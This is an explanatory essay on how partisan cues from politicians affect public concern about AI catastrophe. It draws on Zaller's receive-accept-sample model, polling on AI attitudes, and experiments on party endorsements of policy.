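# Partisan cues and public concern when politicians warn of AI catastrophe

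## What a partisan cue is and what is asked about AI

A partisan cue is information about where a party or its politicians stand on an issue, which voters use to form their own views. Few people have time to work out a view on every public question, and knowing a party's position gives them a shortcut. The idea draws heavily on the work of the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that the public takes its political views largely from elites in government and the media. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to legal immigration, summarizes later research as showing that cues tend to work better when an issue is complex or when people know little about politics.

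Artificial intelligence is complex, and it is new to most voters. Rishi Sunak warned of its dangers in a 2023 speech as British prime minister. In the US Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have worked together on AI legislation, while President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down. The gravest warnings concern AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A politician who gives such a warning tells voters about a danger and which party is worried about it. Voters who focus on the danger may all become more concerned, but those who focus on the speaker may conclude that the issue belongs to one party, and may ignore or resist it if they are on the other side.

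The cues considered here come from political elites, meaning presidents, prime ministers, legislators and party leaders whose statements reach the public. Scientists and company executives also warn of catastrophe, but they do not usually speak for a party. An in-party cue comes from the party a voter supports, and an out-party cue comes from the party the voter opposes. A Democratic senator's speech is therefore an in-party cue to Democrats and an out-party cue to Republicans. Both warnings and dismissals count as cues. For example, Trump gives Republicans an in-party cue against slowing AI development when he argues that a slowdown would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

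Cross-party endorsement occurs when prominent politicians of rival parties publicly take the same position, which makes it harder for a voter to tell which party the position belongs to. Politicians within a party can still disagree. A Republican who hears Hawley call for regulation and Trump argue against a slowdown gets conflicting cues from their own party.

Early American policymaking on AI had few cues of either kind. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois came to pass AI laws. They found broad support across both parties, which they attribute partly to the lack of established partisan cues. They argue that party conflict over a new issue can be set off by how politicians define the problem, what policy tools they propose, which interests take part, and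 which existing policy field the issue becomes part of. Agreement became harder once AI was attached to fields where the parties already had fixed positions. Only about 2% of the legislators they approached answered the survey, and the laws dealt with particular uses of AI, not with catastrophe. Still, if they are right, the content of a warning may matter as much as the speaker's party, and a senator who presents AI as a threat to human control may get a different response from one who presents it as a polluter.

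Salience is how much an issue is on voters' minds and weighs in their political choices. It is separate from opinion, since a person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still vote on the price of food. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the figure was 21%, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%. A politician's warning might raise salience without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

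### Sorting, polarization and the partisan gap

Partisan sorting happens when supporters of each party come to hold that party's position. Polarization happens when opinions move towards opposite extremes, with or without sorting. Pollsters usually report the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on the same question. This gap is a fairly good measure of sorting but a poor measure of polarization.

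In a hypothetical country with two parties of equal size and no independents, half of each party's supporters are concerned about AI catastrophe. Those who are concerned all rate their worry at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the rest all rate theirs at 4. Opinion could then change in several ways.

| | Party A concerned | Party B concerned | Whole country | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
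| Parties sort | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| Concern broadens | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Each party splits into extremes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

When the parties sort, the gap between them grows to 40 points while the national figure stays the same. Nobody becomes more extreme, since everyone is still at 4 or 6. When concern broadens, a fifth of the population changes its mind and the gap stays at zero. In the last row, the worried half of each party moves from 6 to 10 and the unworried half from 4 to 0. Average worry is still 5, but the typical distance from that average grows from 1 point to 5. The country is now deeply polarized, but a pollster would have to ask how strongly people feel to find this out, because neither the gap nor the national percentage would show it.

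Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, calls sorting and polarization "logically independent" and illustrates the point with invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 Democrats, of whom 70 are liberal and 30 conservative, 100 Republicans in the reverse proportion, and 100 moderate independents. If every moderate becomes liberal or conservative and joins a party, and each party grows to 150 members with the same 70–30 mix, no moderates remain, but the gap between the parties' shares of liberals is still 40 points. If instead the 30 conservative Democrats and the 30 liberal Republicans switch parties, the gap rises to 100 points, but the total numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives stay the same.

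Fiorina argues that in the United States the parties' supporters have sorted while the public as a whole has not polarized. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) complicate this view in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*. They argue that only some Republicans and Democrats have polarized over the past twenty years, and that those who have did so across whole domains of policy rather than issue by issue. If that is right, opinion on AI could quickly divide along party lines once voters come to see it as another dispute over regulating business.

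The gap between parties can also widen without anyone changing an opinion, as when people trade parties in Fiorina's example. Fiorina reports that people more often change their positions to fit their party than change parties to fit their positions, but researchers cannot tell which happened from polls that use new respondents each time. They need to interview the same people again.

Partisan cues may also take years to affect public opinion. Fiorina notes that delegates to the parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to diverge only after 1992. A small gap between ordinary Democrats and Republicans soon after politicians divide is therefore weak evidence that cues have no effect.

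Small gaps are also hard to measure. The poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 points for the full sample. If about 700 of them supported each party, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be roughly 7 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Four things that surveys measure

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question. Measuring how politicians' warnings affect public concern therefore requires separating questions about general unease about AI, belief that catastrophe is possible, support for regulation, and trust in whoever would regulate.

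Pollsters ask most often about general unease. Pew Research Center asks whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned in June 2025. A year later, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of all adults were. People may give that answer because they fear for their jobs or dislike fake videos, without thinking about catastrophe.

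Questions about catastrophe are rarer, and small changes in wording seem to affect the answers a great deal. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Ideology overlaps with party but is not the same thing. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% of adults were concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Threatening survival is much less severe than ending the human race, and the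 timing of the polls may also explain some of the difference.

Concern also differs from an estimate of likelihood. In a 2023 survey, YouGov found that Americans ranked possible causes of extinction somewhat differently depending on whether it asked about concern or likelihood. Fear of extinction may also be higher in groups where general unease about AI is lower. In the same survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Yet in October 2026, Navigator Research found frequent users much less likely than others to be more anxious than hopeful about AI. The polls are three years apart, so the contrast is only suggestive.

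A broad label such as "risk" also makes answers harder to interpret. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious, but a respondent could have unemployment in mind as readily as extinction.

Support for regulation is high in both parties. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans want more of it. Independents were lower, at 56%, so party figures may depend on how a pollster classifies them. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, while Navigator lists independents separately. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These figures don't show why people want rules. Someone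 who worries only about privacy may favor regulation, and someone who fears catastrophe may oppose it because they expect China to press ahead regardless.

Trust in the regulator often divides the public differently again. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted. Trump had returned to office two months earlier, so part of the gap over the United States probably reflects views of the president. By June 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively (The Next Web, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Ortutay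 and Sanders add that only about half of each party's supporters prefer their own party on the issue. Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet, which may weaken the cues both parties send.

| Measure | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (D minus R) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General unease | More concerned than excited, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
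| Catastrophe | Concerned that a technology will end the human race, 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 | YouGov |
| Regulation | Want more regulation of AI, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 | Navigator Research |
| Trust | Trust the US to regulate AI, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 | Anderson and Bishop |

The rows come from different months and pollsters, so some of the variation reflects events and polling methods. A single poll allows a cleaner comparison. In the September 2026 survey that Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. But about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more over protecting the environment and competing with China, which they have long disagreed about. This is roughly what Jacobson and colleagues would predict.

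### Two rival expectations

A politician's warning of AI catastrophe might broaden concern, by alerting people of all parties to a danger they had not considered, or divide it, as voters move towards their own party's position or away from the other's. Research on cues gives some support to each expectation. A British university's blog (LSE, 2019) described an experiment on American tax policy in which Democrats choosing between sales and income taxes accepted whichever their party favored, until the researchers told them that sales taxes weigh most on the poor. Voters were most open to cues on unfamiliar policies, and information about consequences reduced the effect. A warning of AI catastrophe combines an unfamiliar subject with a stark consequence, so the finding could support either expectation. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy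 information*, note that the influence of party cues varies dramatically with context and that earlier attempts to explain why produced mixed results.

The two expectations are easier to test if the effect of a warning is broken into parts. The information effect is the change in concern when people hear the warning from a speaker with no party. The cue effect is the further change when they learn the speaker's party. For voters of the opposing party,

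change in concern = information effect + out-party cue effect.

Suppose that half of each party starts concerned and that an unattributed warning raises this share by 8 points, to 58%, in both. When researchers attribute the warning to a Democrat, concern rises to 62% among Democrats but only to 55% among Republicans. Concern has increased in both parties, and a 7-point gap has opened between them. The 3 points lost among Republicans are a backlash, a movement of opinion away from a position because the opposing party has taken it, but this loss is smaller than the 8-point gain from the information. If the out-party cue had instead reduced Republican concern by 12 points, it would have ended at 46%, lower than if the politician had said nothing.

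The key evidence is therefore how concern changes among the speaker's opponents. A rise in their concern is evidence of broadening, even if concern rises faster among the speaker's supporters. If supporters become more concerned and opponents do not change, the warning has divided concern without a net backlash. If opponents become less concerned, it has divided concern and caused a net backlash. The partisan gap can widen in all three cases, so it is not enough on its own to tell which expectation is correct.

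An experiment can isolate these effects by randomly assigning people to hear no warning, an unattributed warning, or a warning from a named party. A survey before and after a real speech cannot isolate them, because other news in the same weeks can also change opinions. Results on one measure also may not hold for another. For example, a warning could raise belief in catastrophe among supporters of both parties and still divide them over whom to trust with the response.

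If cross-party endorsement delays partisan sorting, the gap in concern between the parties' voters should stay small while prominent politicians of both parties agree, and begin to widen after one side withdraws. But politicians may find it easiest to agree on issues that have not yet divided their voters, so the small gap could be the cause of their agreement rather than its result.

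## How politicians' statements move public opinion: the theory

Much of the research on partisan cues starts from the receive-accept-sample model, which Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The model describes three steps from a politician's speech to a voter's poll answer.

First the voter has to receive the message, which means coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who do not. The voter then accepts or rejects the message. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, meaning their existing values and party loyalties, but they need some background knowledge to notice the conflict. People without that knowledge generally accept the messages they receive, as Magazinnik explains in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, lecture slides on the book. A Republican who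 does not know which party worries about AI has no partisan reason to reject a Democrat's warning.

Whatever the voter accepts becomes a "consideration", a reason for leaning one way or the other. When a pollster calls, the voter answers with a rough average of the considerations that come to mind, which tend to be recent ones. Many people may therefore have no settled view of AI catastrophe. Someone who has accepted both a senator's warning and a friend's enthusiasm for chatbots could sound worried one week and relaxed the next, depending on which they heard last. A jump in concern just after a speech may likewise fade as newer considerations come to mind.

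### A worked example

Diermeier and Schnabel (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion*, have built a full mathematical version of the model, but its core is a single multiplication:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given reception).

In this example with invented numbers, a Democratic senator warns of AI catastrophe. Attentive Republicans receive the warning with probability 0.8, but they accept it with probability only 0.1 because they know where it comes from. It therefore changes the minds of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8%, of those who were not already concerned. Inattentive Republicans receive it with probability 0.3 and accept it with probability 0.4, so it changes the minds of 12%. The warning persuades a larger share of inattentive Republicans, although far fewer of them receive it. Republicans in between may be the easiest to move. If they receive the warning with probability 0.55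 and accept it with probability 0.3, it changes the minds of 16.5%.

Democrats have no partisan reason to resist the warning. Attentive Democrats accept it with probability 0.7, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Inattentive Democrats accept it with probability 0.6, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Now suppose prominent Republicans give the same warning. Republican voters lose their reason to resist it, and their acceptance rises to the same level as Democrats'. Attentive Republicans go from 0.08 to 0.56, while inattentive ones go only from 0.12 to 0.18, because most of them still don't hear the warning.

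If Republican politicians mock the warning instead, voters receive two opposing messages. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extended the earlier one-message theory to cover this case. For simplicity, the mockery here reaches people as often as the warning does, and the rates at which voters accept a message from their own party and from the other party are the same for both messages. Half of each group starts out concerned, and a message can change the minds only of people who do not already agree with it.

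| Share concerned | Start | Democrats warn | Both parties warn | Democrats warn, Republicans mock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrats | 50% | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| Inattentive Democrats | 50% | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| Inattentive Republicans | 50% | 56% | 59% | 47% |
| Attentive Republicans | 50% | 54% | 78% | 26% |
| Partisan gap, if a third of each party is attentive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Among attentive Republicans in the last column, the warning persuades 8% of the unconcerned half, which raises the share who are concerned by 4 points. The mockery persuades 56% of the concerned half, which lowers that share by 28 points.

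The table shows the model's two best-known patterns. In what Zaller calls the mainstream effect, politicians agree, and attentive voters of both parties move in the same direction, further than inattentive voters do. In the polarization effect, politicians disagree, and attentive voters of the two parties move apart while inattentive voters mostly stay where they were.

A voter who rejects a message keeps the opinion they had, and Republican concern in the table falls only when Republican politicians argue against the warning. The model therefore does not include backlash in the strict sense, where voters move away from a position because the other party holds it. If an experiment finds that a Democrat's warning alone makes Republicans less worried, that result would need another explanation.

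### Price controls, Vietnam and free trade

Unusually clear evidence of the mainstream effect came in 1971, when President Richard Nixon, a Republican, made a surprise television announcement imposing wage and price controls. This reversed his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised it. Columbia University was surveying political activists at the time. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists hardly changed, since they tended to favor controls already. The public as a whole became about 10 points more favorable over the following weeks. The people who paid the most attention changed their views the most, as the model implies, although activists differ from other voters in more than attention.

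The Vietnam War shows agreement turning into division. In 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorize military force, and an antiwar message reached the public only gradually. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of the book, points out that between 1964 and 1966 moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. If liberals had simply been thinking the war through for themselves, the two groups would have had little reason to move in opposite directions. The model explains the split by assuming that the moderately informed heard mainly the louder pro-war message, while the highly informed also heard the new antiwar one. However, the book applied the full two-message model only to Vietnam.

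Zaller's model did less well in a test on a newer and more technical issue. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) studied Canada's 1988 election, in which the Conservatives backed a free trade agreement with the United States and the other two main parties opposed it. The survey covered 3,609 voters, with about 80 interviews on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception worked as Zaller expected: 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But acceptance did not, because among people who knew the parties' positions, party loyalty and general attitudes to the United States shaped opinion on the agreement no more strongly for the highly aware than for everyone else.

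Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce campaign, anyone who hears the parties' messages can connect those messages to their own values. They also point out that the theory's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Researchers have no agreed way of measuring either, so they can make almost any result fit the theory afterwards. If a warning about AI failed to divide attentive voters, for example, a defender of the theory could reply that the warning had not been intense enough.

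### Shortcut or loyalty

Zaller's model describes when voters accept a cue, but not why. Many researchers see cues as a reasonable shortcut, in which voters rely on the judgement of politicians who usually share their values, much as they would rely on a doctor's. Others put more weight on loyalty, arguing that people want their own side to be right, so they look for reasons to agree with it and discount evidence that it is wrong. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) describes both voters who use cues to make decisions easier and voters who distort information to protect what they already assume.

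If partisan cues are shortcuts, they should matter most to people who know little, and good information about AI should weaken the cues' effect. If cues work through loyalty, knowledge may not weaken their effect, because well-informed partisans are better at defending their party's line. Loyalty could also produce the backlash that Zaller's model leaves out, since agreeing with a disliked politician would be uncomfortable.

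Opinion on the US budget deficit looks more like party loyalty. In December 2007, under the Republican president George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. In December 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, the reverse was true. In both surveys the parties differed most among the best-informed voters. But as Zaller notes, the receive-accept-sample model also predicts this pattern, because informed people hear more of what their party is saying. The deficit's size and causes had also changed in those four years, so some voters may have been responding to those changes rather than to their party.

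Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff think both explanations may credit politicians with too much influence. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes their argument that people who lack information about foreign policy still have principles and take cues from people other than party leaders. A voter who dislikes powerful companies or distrusts new technology might react to AI for that reason before any politician speaks about it.

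### Which comes first, the politician or the policy

Suppose a poll after an election finds that people who fear AI catastrophe mostly voted for the candidate who warned about it. They may have chosen the candidate because of the warning, or already liked the candidate and then adopted the fear. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, separated these possibilities using surveys of the same people before and after campaigns, wars and disasters in several countries. If people vote based on policy, those who held a view before the campaign should move towards the candidate who shares it. Lenz found that this rarely happened. More often, people picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies.

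An earlier article by Lenz, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), reanalyzed four cases and found that some voters learned from news coverage where their party or candidate stood, and many of them then adopted that position. But voters often don't learn these positions. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a university summary of Lenz's book, reports that the share of people who correctly identified the parties' positions in two interviews never passed 50%. A single speech about AI catastrophe is therefore unlikely to divide voters along party lines, because most would not know who had given it.

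*Issue Priming Revisited* (2017) objects that Lenz's analyses largely excluded people who did not report voting for a major party in every interview, and these are the people whose votes an issue might most easily change. Some voters also care enough about an issue to leave their party over it. Zaller describes research on abortion in which well-informed partisans tended to adopt their party's view if they did not consider the issue important. Among those who considered it important, some changed their view and others changed party.

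Few voters currently put AI in that class. If they adopt concern about catastrophe from a politician they like, it may have little effect on how they vote. Zaller reads Lenz as showing that such voters repeat the party line without voting on it. Concern could then divide along party lines in polls while AI remained a low priority for voters, and politicians would feel little pressure to act on it.

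### Predictions for warnings of AI catastrophe

If one party warns and the other stays silent, concern should rise among supporters of both, but faster among the warning party's own. The gap should open mainly among attentive voters. In the worked example, it is 24 points among attentive voters and 3 among inattentive ones, so a poll that reports only party averages could miss most of it. Attentive supporters of the other party are also the group in which to look for backlash. The receive-accept-sample model predicts that their concern will barely change, whereas the loyalty explanation allows it to fall.

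Warnings from both parties should produce the largest rise in concern and little or no partisan gap. Both explanations predict this. In the shortcut explanation, voters should find a warning more credible when politicians who usually disagree both give it. In the loyalty explanation, partisans no longer have to side with an opponent to feel worried. The prediction covers only what the politicians agree on, so voters may still divide over the response if one party wants an international treaty and the other wants to outpace China.

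The partisan gap should be widest when one party warns and the other mocks. Average concern across the country may still hardly change, and in the example it begins and ends at 50%. The outcome also depends on which message voters hear more. A president who dismisses the danger every week will reach inattentive voters who never hear a senator's speech.

When a party is split, its supporters hear both the warning and the dismissal from their own side's politicians. Suppose that attentive Republicans receive both messages with probability 0.8 and accept each with probability 0.35. The warning then adds 14 points to the share who are concerned and the dismissal removes 14, so concern among them stays at 50% even though 28% have changed their minds. The gap with Democrats should be smaller than when the whole party mocks the warning, but a new divide may appear among Republicans, depending on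 which of their politicians they trust. The two messages are unlikely to have equal influence if the president takes a side. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that popular presidents tended to move public opinion towards their position and unpopular ones did not, and presidents are usually popular within their own party.

### Features of AI that change the effect of cues

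Cues work better on some issues than on others. Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders compared a range of international issues in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), and argue that the effect depends on existing public opinion, particularly how far the parties' supporters already disagree. Where they do not yet disagree, a cue can work largely by informing people. General unease about AI fits this case because the two parties' supporters share it about equally.

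Cues should have a stronger effect when an issue is unfamiliar or technically difficult, because voters have few considerations of their own to weigh against a new one. For example, if a voter has two considerations about AI, both at 5 on a scale of worry from 0 to 10, a warning at 10 raises the average to 6.7. For a voter who already has nine considerations at 5, the same warning raises the average only to 5.5.

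In Zaller's model, people are also more open to the other party's messages on unfamiliar issues, because they cannot resist a partisan message until they recognize it as one. A warning should therefore have its best chance of spreading across party lines early, before voters learn which party has taken up the issue. That period could be short. The Canadian free trade agreement was also new and technical, but within a single campaign, voters who knew the parties' positions were judging it by their existing loyalties. Guber describes a slower shift on climate change, which went from a "hard" issue that seemed to need expertise to an "easy" one that many people react to by habit.

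Direct experience and prior unease should weaken the effect of partisan cues. Many people now use AI, and most of them had some opinion of it before any politician warned of catastrophe. But voters who draft emails with a chatbot learn little about whether AI could kill everyone, so experience may make opinions about everyday AI much more resistant to cues than opinions about extinction. Experts also compete with politicians for influence. Page and colleagues found that experts and news commentators moved public opinion, so a scientist's warning could reach voters without a party label.

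Visible incidents could affect public opinion more than any speech. In 1988 only 18% of Americans favored sending troops to Saudi Arabia if Iran threatened it. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded neighboring Kuwait, more than 75% favored sending them. Zaller uses the example to argue that people cannot predict how they will react to a crisis they have not seen, and survey answers about AI catastrophe probably have the same problem. Politicians still influence how people interpret an incident. Zaller also discusses Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009), which compared how casualties and partisan cues affected support for wars from the Second World War to Iraq, and largely found that the cues mattered more. One party might call an AI accident a narrow escape while the other calls it a routine software fault.

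### Leading or following

Politicians try to judge how voters will feel at the next election and choose their positions accordingly, so they may warn about AI because voters are already worried. Warnings and concern would then rise together even if the warnings had no effect. Zaller came to regard his failure to account for this as a serious gap in his 1992 book.

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy privately thought the United States could not hold on in Vietnam, but he believed voters would not re-elect him if he gave it up to the Communists. In September 2002, only 38% of Americans told Gallup they would favor invading Iraq if the United States acted alone, against 79% if other countries took part. Leading Senate Democrats who had resisted President Bush's request for authority to act alone later supported it anyway. In Zaller's view, they expected voters to punish them once Republicans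 attacked them as weak, whatever the polls showed.

Politicians' choices about when to speak bias studies of real speeches. If politicians speak up mainly where they expect to persuade, researchers observe mostly the successes and overestimate the power of cues. These choices also make timing a poor test of whether a speech changed opinion. A senator who expects voters to turn against AI next year may warn about it now, and the speech would then come before the rise in concern without having caused it.

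Researchers have better evidence that a politician is leading opinion when the politician changes position suddenly and against supporters' known wishes, as Nixon did on price controls. They can also check whose opinions change. If a politician is leading, opinion should change most among the politician's attentive supporters, while an alarming event should worry attentive voters of both parties.

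Experiments establish cause more clearly, and they can also separate two ways politicians lead opinion. Kuipers's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.* distinguishes between voters finding a politician's reasoning persuasive and voters adopting the position without being persuaded by the argument. But an experimenter can attribute a warning to a politician who would never give it. The Republicans who do warn of AI catastrophe may be the ones whose voters were already worried. If so, their success would be a poor guide to what would happen if more reluctant Republicans joined them.

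## Experiments on party endorsements of other policies

Researchers usually test partisan cues by describing a policy to participants and telling a random subset that a party or politician supports it. The experiments differ mainly in who endorses the policy and how much participants learn about it. Nearly all of them measure support for a policy, so their results apply more readily to support for AI regulation than to the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

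### A party's position against a policy's content

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave college students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and then guaranteed a job, while others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month and ended permanently after a year and a half. In one version of the report, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and in the other the figures were reversed. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

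| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh welfare plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, and conservatives preferred the generous Republican plan to the harsh Democratic one. In a second study, when Cohen left the parties out, liberals rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31, so the students had not simply skipped the details. Liberals rated the harsh plan 5.00 when it came from Democrats and the generous one 3.20 when it came from Republicans. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as closely as the others did, which fits the loyalty explanation of cues better than the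 shortcut explanation.

A later study in the same article suggests how this happens. Cohen described a job training program to 49 liberal students and told about half of them that Democrats opposed it. The students then wrote editorials that they believed a policy institute would use. Of those told nothing about the parties, 76% wrote in favor of the program, while 71% of those told that Democrats opposed it wrote against it. The cue also changed what students thought the program was. Those who knew of the Democrats' opposition were more likely to think of it as menial, badly paid work, although everyone had read the same description.

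"AI risk" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "job training". A voter whose party takes the warnings seriously may picture a system that nobody can switch off, while a voter whose party mocks them may picture a chatbot that gets facts wrong. The two could give a pollster different answers without disagreeing about either scenario. Asking voters directly about their party's influence would probably not help. Cohen's students rated the influence of the plan's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

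These studies were small, with 72 students in the main analysis of the first, or about nine for each combination of plan, supporters and ideology. Cohen had also selected strong partisans who cared about welfare. The large effects of party are still convincing, but Cohen could easily have missed a modest effect of the plan's content. Because support from one party always came with opposition from the other, the results cannot show whether students were following their own party or rejecting the other.

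Cohen also found, unexpectedly, that students of both ideologies rated a plan more highly when it contradicted the reputation of the party supporting it. When Republicans supported the plan, the generous version averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. The equivalent result for Democratic support was weaker and could have been due to chance. If the pattern is real, a Republican who wants strict rules for AI companies might be more persuasive than a Democrat who wants the same rules.

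### What happens when people know more

John Bullock argued in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) that many experiments exaggerate the power of party cues because they tell people little else about the policy. If a question contains one vague sentence about a policy and the name of a party, the party is the most useful information in it. In two experiments on health care policy, Bullock described a proposal in some detail and varied both its content and the parties' positions on it. People's opinions responded to the content at least as much as to the cues. Bullock also found no sign that cues stopped people from thinking about the policy.

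Tappin and McKay's 2026 study supports the same conclusion. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that people relied less on partisan cues when they had clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Thinking harder may not help people who know only which party supports a policy.

A senator who explains what a proposed AI law would require may therefore depend less on party loyalty than one who only says that AI is dangerous. Explanation probably helps more with laws than with the danger itself. Although a reader can tell whether $250 a month is enough for a family to live on, almost no voter can judge whether a future AI system would resist being shut down, so even well-informed voters have to decide whom to trust on that question.

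### Leaders who attract and leaders who repel

To separate following one's own side from rejecting the other, researchers have to name one politician at a time. *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) did this during the 2008 presidential election with endorsements from the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Barack Obama. People became less supportive of a policy when they heard that the opposing candidate endorsed it, but their own candidate's endorsement did not make them more supportive. In another experiment, an endorsement from President George W. Bush likewise reduced support among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. Party labels had no such effect, so voters seem to have been reacting to the politicians themselves. By that logic, a warning about AI from "Democrats in Congress" would provoke less resistance among Republicans than one from a famous Democrat.

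This is evidence of backlash, which the receive-accept-sample model does not include. In a short summary of the research, Nicholson (2014) concludes that presidents are likely to meet opposition to their proposals simply because of their party. But everyone in these experiments read about the policy, including those who saw no endorsement. The results therefore measure only the effect of the out-party cue, not the effect of learning about the policy, which could outweigh it.

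Other researchers have found that voters do follow their own party's leaders. In *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and found that partisans changed their policy views in response to leaders of both parties.

The clearest evidence of in-party influence comes from an experiment involving Donald Trump, who took both liberal and conservative positions on several issues during his first presidential campaign. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used these contradictions to separate loyalty to a leader from commitment to an ideology. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, the study randomly divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered questions on issues such as immigration, guns and the minimum wage with no mention of Trump.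 Another first read that Trump had taken the liberal position, and the third that he had taken the conservative one. Many people moved towards the position they had read about. Strong Republicans who read that Trump favored a minimum wage above $10 an hour became more likely to favor it too.

In Barber and Pope's experiment, the people who followed Trump most readily were strong Republicans, those who approved of him, those who called themselves conservative and those who knew little about politics. The first two groups fit the loyalty explanation, and the last fits the shortcut explanation. Cohen found no such difference by political knowledge. However, his students had read a detailed report, while Barber and Pope's respondents saw only a short question.

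Nicholson's candidates may have had less influence because their supporters already knew roughly what positions they held, or because few Republicans were as attached to McCain or to Bush in 2008 as many later became to Trump. Either way, Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that Trump could move a substantial number of Republicans towards supporting AI regulation if he called for it. The experiment is weaker evidence about other Republican politicians, since a senator such as Josh Hawley has a much smaller following.

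### When both parties agree

Adam Berinsky's experiment on war comes closest to AI catastrophe in its stakes. Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about sending troops to South Korea, and varied the reasons for going, the likely casualties and the two parties' positions. Support was between 12 and 22 points higher when both parties favored intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons and the expected casualties had a smaller effect, moving support by 5 to 12 points. This comparison cannot show how much endorsement by both parties adds to endorsement by one.

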